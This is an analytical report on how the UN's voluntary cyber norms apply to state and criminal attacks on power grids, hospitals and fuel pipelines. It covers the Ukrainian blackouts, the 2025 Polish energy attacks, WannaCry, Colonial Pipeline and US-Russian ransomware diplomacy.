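Both camps agreed on a permanent forum, which diplomats call the Global Mechanism, and the General Assembly endorsed it without a vote on 1 December 2025. According to *UN Cyber Processes*, a guide by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, it works in five-year cycles. States meet in a plenary session in each of the first four years and review the arrangements in the fifth.

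The change saves diplomats from negotiating a successor to each temporary group every few years, but it may also slow them down. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, published by the EU-backed cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, argues that each temporary group's approaching end forced states to agree on a text. A permanent body has no such deadline. The argument is plausible, although the fifth GGE failed to agree despite its deadline.

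Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, chairs the Mechanism, which held its first plenary session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNIDIR's summary of the meeting, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, shows that states adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 and discussed threats and the voluntary norms on the second day.

Between plenaries, two thematic groups do the more detailed work. One deals with specific security problems and the other with training and technical help, which poorer countries need to protect their infrastructure under norm G. Many developing countries also want a UN fund to pay for this help, but the second working group left that question open. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, a report from an internet policy observatory, explains that states created the thematic groups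 because long plenary speeches had left little time for practical detail. Governments argued over who would run the groups before López confirmed the four co-facilitators at the July session.

UNODA has scheduled the first thematic meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026, so the groups had not yet met as of 5 December. The groups can send draft recommendations to the plenary but cannot adopt them. The plenary decides by consensus, so a single state can block any recommendation. Iran and Israel both defended the consensus rule in their 2025 statements.

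## What has been done to power grids since 2015?

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to follow the new norms, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. It was the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*. Ukrainian officials soon blamed the security services of Russia, which had introduced the Assembly's resolution.

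### The Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016

The attackers hit three regional distribution companies, which carry power from the main grid to homes and businesses. Investigators from SANS, a training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, worked on the case from 25 December. The intruders had spent months inside the companies' networks, stealing passwords and learning how staff ran the grid. They then took over the control systems remotely and opened the breakers at more than two dozen substations. They also erased much of the companies' data, which slowed the investigation, eWeek reported.

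Staff switched to manual operation and closed the breakers. The outages lasted one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university course notes. The companies could not immediately return to normal because the attackers had also corrupted the built-in software of some control equipment.

The next attack, just before midnight on 17 December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour by disabling a single substation on the high-voltage transmission network. In 2015 people had opened the breakers one at a time, but this time a program later named Industroyer sent the commands, using the communication protocols that grid equipment uses. Analysts at Dragos, an American industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable the devices that protect equipment from electrical faults. If that had worked, engineers might have damaged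 the grid when they restored power.

Researchers attribute both attacks to a group they call Sandworm, which Western governments identify as a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Russia denies involvement. It also denied taking part in the fighting that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, so it never argued that the blackouts were lawful acts of war. If the attribution is right, both attacks fit norm F closely, because a state deliberately interrupted a public electricity supply far from the front.

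### After the invasion of 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In April, Ukraine's computer emergency response team and the Slovak security company ESET found a new version of Industroyer at a Ukrainian energy company, set to open breakers at high-voltage substations on the evening of 8 April. The defenders stopped it in time. A Ukrainian official said that about two million people would otherwise have lost power, though nobody can check that estimate. ESET attributed the attempt to Sandworm.

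The foiled attack shows that norm F, read literally, does not cover attempts that fail, a gap the Eastmere cases did not reveal.

Sandworm caused an outage on 10 October 2022, according to the security company Mandiant, which published its findings a year later. The intruders gained access to the computer that supervised a Ukrainian utility's substations and used the control software already installed there to open the breakers. Russia fired missiles at power stations and substations across Ukraine the same day, and Mandiant could not say whether the two attacks were coordinated. It did not name the utility or reveal how many people lost power or for how long, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the intrusion from that of the missiles.

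In January 2024 an attack cut off heating instead of electricity in Lviv, in western Ukraine, where a company pumps hot water from central plants to blocks of flats. Attackers sent false commands to the company's controllers, which then misread the temperature and let cold water circulate. More than 600 buildings went without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos described the case that July but did not blame a particular group. The outage is the longest loss of a public service in this record that software alone clearly caused.

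### Poland, December 2025

The attacks on Poland on 29 December 2025 are a simpler case for norm F because Poland is not at war with Russia. During a cold spell with snowstorms, intruders struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large heat and power plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, compares the attacks to arson.

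At the wind and solar farms, the attackers got in through internet-facing security devices that required a password but no second proof of identity. Much of the equipment behind these devices still had its factory-set passwords. The attackers then disabled the controllers that connect each farm to the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. Poland's grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the large heating plant, where suspicious activity had begun months earlier, security software blocked the wiper.

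In August 2026, the team revealed that the attackers had got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the grid operator used, into the plant's control systems. They explored those systems for a week, then stopped a steam turbine and its water treatment equipment. The plant's operators began repairs while the attackers still had access, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

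The plant's managers nearly missed the attack. Contractors were doing maintenance that morning, so the managers assumed a contractor had made a mistake, and they reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected sabotage because it knew about the other sites, but it took more than three months to prove this. The attackers had wrecked the device they used to get in, and the operators had unknowingly erased other evidence when they reset the controllers. Operators could easily mistake a similar attack on a single plant for a fault, because there would be no others to compare it with.

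Investigators disagree about which Russian group was responsible:

- CERT Polska found that the servers and hijacked routers behind the attack largely matched those of a group that the technology company Cisco calls Static Tundra. It knew of no earlier destructive attack by that group.
- ESET studied the wiper and attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence, because the program and the methods resembled Sandworm's earlier work.
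- Dragos, which helped one of the victims respond, blamed a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm. It had moderate confidence in this finding, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*.

CERT Polska considered the resemblance to Sandworm's programs too general to prove that Sandworm took part, but it did not rule this out. A second wiper, used against the manufacturing company, had no distinctive features to compare with earlier code, and a large language model had probably written most of it.

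Governments have since sided with CERT Polska's evidence. In the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, Britain and EU member states attribute the attack to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* statement also holds Centre 16 responsible for sabotage of Polish heat and power plants, and calls on Russia to respect the UN norms. The dispute over which agency carried out the attack matters less for norm F than for investigators, because a state is responsible for both its military intelligence service and its security service.

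If Russia was responsible, it breached norm F even though no one lost power, because the attackers deliberately damaged equipment at energy sites in a country with which Russia was not at war. The British government said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. That claim is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's analysis, which gives nearly half a million as the number of customers who get heat from the large plant. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the power system was never at risk.

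### Did the United States black out Caracas?

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas, and parts of the city lost power. President Trump said the lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise we have". General Dan Caine, America's most senior military officer, said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had layered "different effects" to clear a path for the raid. As RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* points out, neither man explained what Cyber Command did. It may have supplied intelligence, disrupted the grid or done both.

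Unnamed American officials were more specific, telling *The New York Times* that a cyber operation had cut power to most of Caracas for a few minutes, and for three days to some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was seized. Goodin (2026), in *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*, reported the account but was not convinced by it.

There is evidence of a physical attack too. According to Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, videos, photographs and accounts from the city show serious damage to at least three substations. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reports that Venezuela's state power company also said substations had been knocked out as part of a planned manoeuvre. Physical damage would explain a three-day outage better than open breakers would, since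 crews can close breakers in hours.

The blackout is well established, and a spokesperson confirmed Cyber Command's part in the raid, saying it was "proud to support" the operation. It is plausible but unproven that software caused the blackout. If it did, the United States may have breached norm F, depending on whether cutting the power was lawful. That depends largely on whether the raid was lawful. Either way, Trump's remark is unusual because he hinted at responsibility and presented it as an achievement, while governments accused of attacking grids normally deny it.

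### The Iran war

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran led to many warnings about power supplies but no publicly confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack. Hours before the ceasefire in April, American agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran had broken into programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. The National (2026) reported that the intrusions could affect water and energy supplies if operators did not act.

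A more serious incident came to light in Britain, where a small power plant was offline for four days in July 2026, according to press reports. *The Telegraph*'s sources blamed hackers linked to Iran. Britain had let the United States use its bases for operations described as "defensive", The Irish Times noted in *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the energy minister, Michael Shanks, had confirmed that a cyber incident affected a "small-scale energy generator", and that the shutdown had no noticeable effect on the national supply. Shanks would not comment on who was behind the incident, or on when and where it happened, The Jerusalem Post reported.

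Such tension also produces false alarms. When parts of Israel lost power on 26 November 2026, an Indian newspaper reported a cyberattack and asked whether Iran was behind it. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) repeated the report the next day but warned that nobody had confirmed the cause. According to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026), the Israel Electric Corporation had already blamed a short circuit, and the outage had lasted about 20 minutes.

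### When may an army cut the power?

Power grids have no general immunity from attack in war. An army has to judge whether each individual plant or substation, such as the Eastmere substation, is a military target. It cannot treat a whole national grid as a target just because some soldiers use its electricity.

Some power stations can be lawful military targets. In 2000 Ethiopian aircraft bombed a new power station in Eritrea that was meant to supply, among other users, a port with a naval base. An international claims commission ruled in 2005, with one member dissenting, that the station had been a lawful target.

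Even then, the attack must be proportionate, and most of the harm from losing a power station happens elsewhere, when water pumps stop, hospitals run out of generator fuel or flats freeze. Lawyers disagree about how many of these indirect effects an attacker has to consider, but it is easy to foresee that cutting power in Ukraine in January will leave people without heat.

The attacker's purpose also affects whether a strike is lawful. Breaking civilian morale does not count as a military advantage, and the law forbids attacks whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. *The New York Times*, quoted in ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, described Russia's campaign against Kyiv's heat and electricity in January 2026 as an effort to wear down morale and win concessions in peace talks. If that was the aim, the strikes were unlawful.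 The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over an earlier missile campaign against the Ukrainian grid. That campaign began on 10 October 2022, the day of the outage that Mandiant described.

It is also unclear how far the main rules on choosing targets cover software. They apply to "attacks", which a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence. A missile strike on a substation is plainly violent, but a command to a circuit breaker may not be. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that disabling a system counts as an attack even without physical damage, because civilians would otherwise lose much of their protection. Israel's deputy attorney general took a narrower view in 2020, saying that loss of function alone was not enough, although an operation that could be expected to kill or injure people would count.

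Whether a blackout counts as an attack affects what norm F covers in wartime. On the Red Cross's view, a wartime blackout that serves no military purpose is an unlawful attack on civilians and therefore breaches the norm. On the Israeli view, a brief blackout that hurts nobody might not be an attack, so the victim would have to show that it broke some other rule. The Red Cross has the better argument, because a blackout can leave families without heating even when the substation is undamaged.

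### Software compared with missiles

Missiles and drones have done far more damage to Ukraine's grid than software has. The International Energy Agency reported in 2024 that, over the previous two years, Russian forces had occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity, and that missiles and drones had damaged about half of its large substations. After one wave of strikes in November 2022, President Zelensky said more than ten million people had no electricity. The largest blackout known to have been caused by software affected 225,000 customers (households or businesses) and lasted six hours at most.

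Much of the difference comes from how hard the damage is to repair. Ukrainian crews could undo the 2015 attack by closing breakers, and the smaller Polish plant restarted after its operators reloaded their control programs from backups. But a large transformer that burns after a missile strike can take a year or more to replace, and the attacker can hit the new one too. Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges, but no publicly known cyberattack on a grid has yet wrecked a large generator or transformer.

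However, software is cheaper than missiles, and a state can use it against targets where a missile strike would start a war. Russia could not have bombed 30 Polish wind farms without risking a conflict with NATO. A wartime comparison is therefore a poor measure of how useful software is to a state that wants to hurt a country without fighting it.

### The record so far

| Date and place | Effect | Duration | Who was blamed | Setting |
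|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, western Ukraine | About 225,000 customers lost electricity | 1–6 hours | Sandworm (Russia) | Conflict in eastern Ukraine |
| December 2016, Kyiv | Part of the city lost electricity | About 1 hour | Sandworm (Russia) | Conflict in eastern Ukraine |
| April 2022, Ukraine | None; defenders stopped the attack | None | Sandworm (Russia) | Full-scale war |
| October 2022, Ukraine | Outage of unknown size during missile strikes | Not published | Sandworm (Russia) | Full-scale war |
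| January 2024, Lviv | More than 600 buildings lost heating | Almost 2 days | Dragos named no group | Full-scale war |
| December 2025, Poland | Equipment ruined and a turbine stopped; no customer lost supply | Brief stoppage at one plant | FSB, according to governments; Sandworm, according to ESET | Poland not at war |
| January 2026, Caracas | Parts of the city lost electricity; role of software unproven | Minutes to 3 days, according to unnamed officials | United States | Military raid |
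| July 2026, Britain | Small generator offline; no noticeable effect on supply | 4 days, according to press reports | Iran-linked hackers, according to press reports | Aftermath of the Iran war |

Only four of these eight cases are well-documented instances of software cutting off electricity or heat to the public. All four happened in Ukraine during its conflict with Russia. Where investigators have published a duration, the electricity was back within six hours and the heating within two days. Caracas would be a fifth case if the American officials' account is correct, and it also happened during a military operation.

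The attacks cluster around wars, even when the target country is not fighting in one. Poland is one of Ukraine's main supporters, and Britain had helped the United States against Iran. But no attack left the public without power in either country. In the eleven years since the norms were adopted, no state has been publicly confirmed to have used software to black out a country with which it was not in armed conflict.

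That finding covers only what has become public. The operator of the smaller Polish plant nearly recorded the attack there as a contractor's mistake, and other operators may have made the same error and never had it corrected. A long blackout across a major city would be much harder to overlook, so the record is more reliable for large attacks than for small ones.

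## What has been done to hospitals and pipelines, and do the norms reach criminal gangs?

The attackers who cut Ukraine's power chose their targets and studied them for months. Hospitals have more often suffered from malware that nobody aimed at them, or from criminals seeking money. Norm F covers deliberate acts by states, so it is poorly suited to both kinds of hospital incident.

### Malware that spread by itself

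On Friday 12 May 2017, computers in British hospitals began to lock their files and display a demand for payment. The cause was WannaCry, ransomware that also worked as a worm, copying itself from machine to machine without anyone having to open a file. It exploited a Windows flaw using a technique that the US National Security Agency had developed and an unidentified group had published a month earlier. WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. That Friday evening, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped it from locking more machines. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

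WannaCry disrupted 81 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services in England, and five of them had to send ambulances elsewhere. Digital Health reported that NHS England estimated that 19,494 appointments were cancelled, including those of at least 139 patients urgently referred for possible cancer. NHS England told the auditors that it did not plan to establish the actual number. Five months after the attack, the Department of Health still did not know what the disruption had cost, according to Public Finance's *NHS ‘did not heed warnings’ before WannaCry ransomware attack* (2017). The department later estimated the cost at £92 million, mostly for restoring computer systems.

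Britain had also left its hospitals exposed. All the affected organisations had the same security weaknesses and could have taken simple steps to protect themselves, according to *NHS cyber attack*, a summary by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Under norm G, states should protect their own infrastructure, so a government that complains of a breach of norm F may itself have fallen short of norm G.

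NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. It displayed a ransom note, but victims could not recover their files by paying, so it was really a wiper. Western governments attribute it to Sandworm, the Russian military unit they also blame for the Ukrainian blackouts.

NotPetya disabled computers at Ukrainian banks, ministries and energy companies, then spread through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild most of its computer network. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. According to American prosecutors, Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost the use of its systems for surgery, heart care and medical imaging for about a week.

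The makers of these programs probably had no wish to harm the particular hospitals they hit. Norm F covers ICT activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, and intent is easier to establish for NotPetya. If the attribution is right, Russia meant to disable systems in Ukraine that any government would call critical, so releasing NotPetya fell under norm F even if the harm in Pennsylvania was an accident.

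On a narrow reading, a state breaks norm F only if it sets out to damage critical infrastructure, and there is no sign that whoever released WannaCry did. On a wider reading, its makers did intend such damage, because they meant it to lock every computer it could reach and must have known that some would belong to hospitals. Many legal systems treat a result as intended if the person responsible knew it was practically certain. The wider reading is more sensible, because under the narrow one a state could escape blame by taking less care over where its software went.

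The requirement that the act also break international law is a bigger obstacle. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued in 2018 that cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty break no specific rule unless they also breach the ban on intervention. That ban concerns coercion, and a worm that reaches a hospital by chance is not an attempt to coerce anyone. On the British government's view of the law, North Korea may therefore not have breached norm F when WannaCry disrupted British hospitals. France treats sovereignty as a rule in its own right, so it could more easily have argued that such an attack was unlawful.

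### Ransomware in hospitals

Criminal gangs attack hospitals because a hospital that can't see its patients' records has a strong reason to pay. On 14 May 2021 a gang called Conti locked computers across Ireland's public health service, eight weeks after an employee opened a malicious email attachment. The service shut down its whole network to contain the damage, and staff went back to pen and paper. The Irish government refused to pay. Conti handed over the decryption key for free within a week, but the service still needed about four months to restore its systems.

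An attack on a shared supplier can affect more hospitals than an attack on a single hospital. Change Healthcare, an American company that passes claims and payments between insurers, pharmacies and hospitals, had to disconnect its systems in February 2024 after an attack by the gang ALPHV. Some pharmacies could not check whether a patient's insurance would cover a prescription. About three-quarters of the hospitals that answered a survey by the American Hospital Association said the attack had directly affected patient care. The company's owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom, but the criminals kept data on roughly 190 million people.

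In June 2024 the gang Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. Hospitals could no longer match donated blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they relied on type O, which most patients can safely receive, and the health service appealed for donors. The two worst-affected trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 operations and other procedures. A year later one of the trusts, King's College Hospital, confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to the death.

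Hospitals can seldom trace a death to an attack in this way, because patients also die of their illnesses. In *Hacked to Pieces*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) looked for an effect on deaths statistically, by combining a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

The researchers focused on patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, and compared them with patients who had been discharged or had died there during the previous five weeks. Comparing all deaths before and after an attack would be misleading, because a hospital under attack turns ambulances away and so treats a different mix of patients.

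Sicker patients stay in hospital longer, so those still there on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left. To allow for this, the researchers measured the same gap in death rates at similar hospitals that were not attacked, in the same state but a different local market. They subtracted that gap from the gap at the attacked hospitals to estimate the effect of the attack.

Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raised the death rate among patients already in hospital by 1.27 percentage points, from an average of about 3.7%. The rise was 1.40 points when they compared attacked hospitals with ones that gangs attacked later. Both estimates amount to roughly one extra death for every 75 such patients. They found no significant increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, which took in many of the patients the attacked hospital could not treat.

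The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The margin of error on the main estimate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Excluding two large attacks that each hit many hospitals lowers the estimate only slightly, to 1.15 points, but the statistical evidence for it becomes weak. In an earlier draft, McGlave and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.77 points, so the result also depends on choices of method. In that draft they found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so it is unclear whether the attacks killed people who would otherwise have recovered or hastened deaths that were already close. The data exclude younger patients with private insurance.

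Still, the finding matters for the norms, because a government can no longer treat an attack on a hospital's computers as only a financial crime. The gangs have not stopped, and health care was the sector they attacked most in the United States in 2025, according to the FBI's annual figures. Published accounts of those figures conflict. AHA (2026) reports 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches, while TechTarget's *FBI IC3* reports 278 ransomware attacks and the same 182 breaches. Since 278 and 182 add up to 460, one account is probably wrong about whether the larger number includes the breaches. The AHA's security adviser, John Riggi, says most of the attackers belong to foreign gangs, primarily Russian-speaking ones.

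There is little doubt that these attacks were intentional, or that hospitals count as critical infrastructure, since states singled out health care for protection in 2021. But norm F applies only to what states do or knowingly support. Governments had to face this limit when a gang interrupted fuel supplies to the eastern United States.

### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel along more than 5,500 miles of pipe, from refineries on the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor. It supplies nearly half the fuel the East Coast uses. On 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's office network. A gang called DarkSide had locked systems on that network, apparently after getting in through an old remote-access account that the company had not meant to keep in use.

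The company itself stopped the fuel. The employee alerted a supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt, and staff had shut the entire pipeline by 6:10 a.m. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, Blount (2021), the chief executive, told a committee of the House of Representatives that nobody knew at that point where the attack had started or how far it had spread. The company feared that the malware would reach, or had already reached, the operational technology that runs the pipeline, so it closed everything as the surest way to contain the attack.

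Restarting took much longer. Staff ran some local lines by hand within hours, but many of the older workers who knew how had been retiring, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* reports. Colonial's executives decided paying would be faster, and Blount authorised a $4.4 million ransom against the authorities' usual advice. The company began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May. In the meantime, drivers had rushed to fill their tanks, petrol prices had jumped and some filling stations had run dry. The Justice Department recovered most of the ransom a month later, according to Tucker and Fox's *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack* (2021).

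If a state had done this, it would have had a weak defense in arguing that it had only locked office computers and that Colonial had chosen to close the pipeline. An attacker can foresee that a pipeline operator will often shut down when it finds an intruder next to its control systems. Norm F also covers impairment, so it could apply even if the pipes didn't break.

Cyberattacks have also interrupted fuel sales in Iran without affecting the fuel itself. In October 2021 an attack disabled the system that lets Iranians buy subsidised petrol with a government-issued card, causing long queues at filling stations. In December 2023 another attack put about 70% of the country's stations out of service. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed the second attack, and said it had warned the emergency services beforehand and deliberately spared some stations. No state has acknowledged either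 attack. Any advance warning may have reduced the harm, but if a state was responsible, that state still interrupted a service to the public.

DarkSide, by contrast, operated for profit. President Biden said soon after the Colonial Pipeline attack that there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with criminals on its territory. American officials suspected a tacit bargain under which Russia left the gangs alone as long as they spared Russian targets, according to The Soufan Center's *Virtually Held Hostage* (2021).

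The leaders of Conti, the gang that attacked the Irish health service, declared "full support" for Russia on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion of Ukraine began, and threatened to retaliate against anyone who attacked Russia online. This declaration does not prove that Conti took orders from the Russian government. The Cipher Brief's *Fighting Back Against the Ransomware Gangs* reports that some of the gang's Ukrainian members were so angry that they leaked more than 60,000 of its internal messages.

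### Sixteen sectors off limits

Biden met President Putin in Geneva on 16 June 2021, five weeks after the pipeline reopened. He gave Putin a list of sixteen sectors, including energy and water, that the United States already defined as critical infrastructure. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021), he described them as "off limits to attack". The two presidents agreed that experts from both countries would work out what this meant in practice and follow up on specific cases.

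Biden also told reporters that responsible countries must act against ransomware criminals on their own territory. This went further than norm C, which leaves out ordinary cybercrime. VOA reported that after a phone call with Putin on 9 July, Biden said he expected Russia to act against an operation from its soil "even though it's not sponsored by the state", if the United States supplied enough information about who was behind it.

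The demand was a fair test of the idea behind norm C. It dealt with a government's two easiest excuses, that the culprits have nothing to do with the state and that the government does not know who they are. Biden also set a rough deadline, saying that the world would find out within six months to a year whether the arrangement worked.

It was a less pure test of a voluntary norm, because Biden added a threat. When a reporter asked about penalties, Biden said that Putin knew the United States had significant cyber capabilities and would use them if Russia violated "these basic norms". He had also appealed to Russia's interests by asking Putin how he would feel if ransomware struck the pipelines from Russia's oil fields. Putin had replied that it would matter.

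### What Russia did next

The first results were poor. In early July REvil, another gang that researchers believe operated from Russia, attacked customers of the American software company Kaseya and reached an estimated 1,500 businesses. Its websites went offline later that month, but some had returned by September. Also in September, Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director, said he saw "no indication" that Russia had acted against the gangs, CBS News reported.

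Officials had begun to cooperate privately. *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), by the Russian think tank PIR Center, describes regular talks between teams under Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council and Anne Neuberger of the White House. By September the two countries had resumed work under a 1999 treaty on legal assistance, which they had barely used for years. They reopened a line between their computer emergency response teams and exchanged lists of the infrastructure each considered critical. In October Neuberger said that the United States had given Russia information about particular criminals, and that Russia had committed to act on it.

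On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, said it had raided the REvil gang at the request of the United States. Officers detained 14 people, according to The Record. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an American official said that one of those arrested was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. A different gang, DarkSide, had carried out that attack, so the man had apparently worked with both. The official credited Biden's diplomacy for the arrests.

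Some security experts thought Russia could have made the arrests months earlier and was now using them as a distraction while its troops massed near Ukraine, according to Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022). Hackers had also defaced or disabled Ukrainian government websites that same day. The White House official said the arrests were unrelated to Ukraine but would not speak for the Kremlin's motives.

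The cooperation ended with the full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February. Adlam's *The US won’t cooperate with Russia on ransomware anymore* reports that the State Department said its channel on ransomware criminals was no longer active because of Russia's "brutal and unjustified war". TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity* reports Khramov's complaint in April that the United States had closed the channel unilaterally, just after Russia had proposed joint measures to protect both countries' infrastructure. Both sides say the United States withdrew, but they disagree about whether Russia had given it good reason.

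Russian courts continued with some of the cases. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four REvil members to several years in prison. Paganini (2024), in *Four REvil Ransomware members sentenced for hacking and money laundering*, called this a rare conviction of Russian gang members in their own country. In June 2025 another court sentenced four more to five years but released them for time already served in custody, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*.

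### Did the pressure work?

US officials disagreed about whether attacks had fallen, and their data were too incomplete to settle the question. On 3 November 2021 Chris Inglis, the national cyber director, told Congress he had seen a "discernible decrease" in attacks from Russia since the summit, though he said it was too soon to know why. The next day the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said she had seen no "material change", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Incomplete data from ransomware victims leave lawmakers concerned where attacks stand*. Two weeks later an FBI official also contradicted Inglis but admitted that the bureau saw about 20% of intrusions at best, The Washington Times (2021) reported.

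Even a real decrease in attacks might have had causes other than Kremlin action. According to The Record, Inglis suggested in September that the gangs had "gone cold and quiet" to wait for the pressure to ease. The United States and its partners were also attacking REvil's servers that autumn, which could have reduced the gang's attacks, and European police arrested several of its associates.

In the summer of 2021, representatives of a new gang, BlackMatter, promised to leave critical infrastructure alone. A White House official took this as a sign that the pressure on Russia was working, according to The Record's *White House sees 'sign' in new ransomware group's pledge*, but some researchers suspected that BlackMatter was DarkSide under a new name. In September the gang attacked a large grain cooperative in Iowa, which told BlackMatter that it counted as critical infrastructure. The gang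 disagreed, exploiting the definition of critical infrastructure that governments had left unsettled in norm F.

The DarkSide network seems to have outlived BlackMatter too. In 2022 the FBI said many of the developers and money launderers for the ALPHV gang were linked to DarkSide and BlackMatter. ALPHV later attacked Change Healthcare, so some of the people behind the Colonial shutdown may have been involved, less than three years later, in the most disruptive attack yet on American health care.

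American figures from after the cooperation ended are also inconclusive. Ransomware incidents that banks and other financial firms reported to the US Treasury rose by 25% from 2022 to 2023, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). They then fell from 1,512 to 1,476 in 2024, while payments fell by a third, to $734 million, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FinCEN ransomware payments peaked in 2023*. The Treasury attributes the decline partly to American and British police operations against the gangs, according to Money Laundering News' *Has Ransomware Peaked* (2025). One of these operations, in December 2023, targeted ALPHV, which responded by encouraging its partners to attack hospitals.

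On balance, the pressure changed the Russian authorities' behavior more clearly than the gangs'. Within seven months of the summit, Russia had arrested people it had previously left alone, which suggests that it had tolerated them by choice and not because it could not find them. But there is no reliable evidence that the arrests reduced the number of attacks, and the gangs' ability to regroup is well documented.

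The episode is also weak evidence for the power of norm C. Russia had accepted the norm six years earlier but had done little about the gangs. It acted only after Biden had raised the matter in person, threatened a response and supplied names through a legal assistance treaty. The norm at most gave Biden a standard to appeal to, and he had to go beyond its wording to cover criminals at all. Russia also treated the cooperation as over once the talks ended, although norm C applies whether or not a state has good relations with the victim.

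In December 2025 Khramov said that cooperation could resume under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). Without Russia's help, American prosecutors have to wait for suspects to travel. In Rome, Italian police arrested Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who had helped gangs break into American companies, and an American court later sentenced him to 81 months in prison, the Justice Department announced. Ransomware hit 14 of America's 16 critical infrastructure sectors in 2025, SC Media reported, and the FBI received 3,611 complaints about it, up from 3,156 the year before.

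## Is it a breach to hide in another state's infrastructure without damaging it?

A state that wants to be able to attack infrastructure later has to stay hidden, sometimes for years, and may damage nothing in that time, whereas a ransomware gang has to reveal itself to collect a ransom.

Intruders had been inside the Ukrainian power companies' networks for months before the companies lost control of their breakers in December 2015. If staff had found the intruders in November, they would have had to guess whether they were dealing with spies or saboteurs. Under the wording of norm F, the breach came only when the attackers took control of the breakers.

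### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented case of pre-positioning is the work of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. Microsoft and the cyber agencies of five countries described the group publicly in May 2023, after it had broken into organisations on the American mainland and on Guam, a US island in the western Pacific with large military bases. At that point, Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026).

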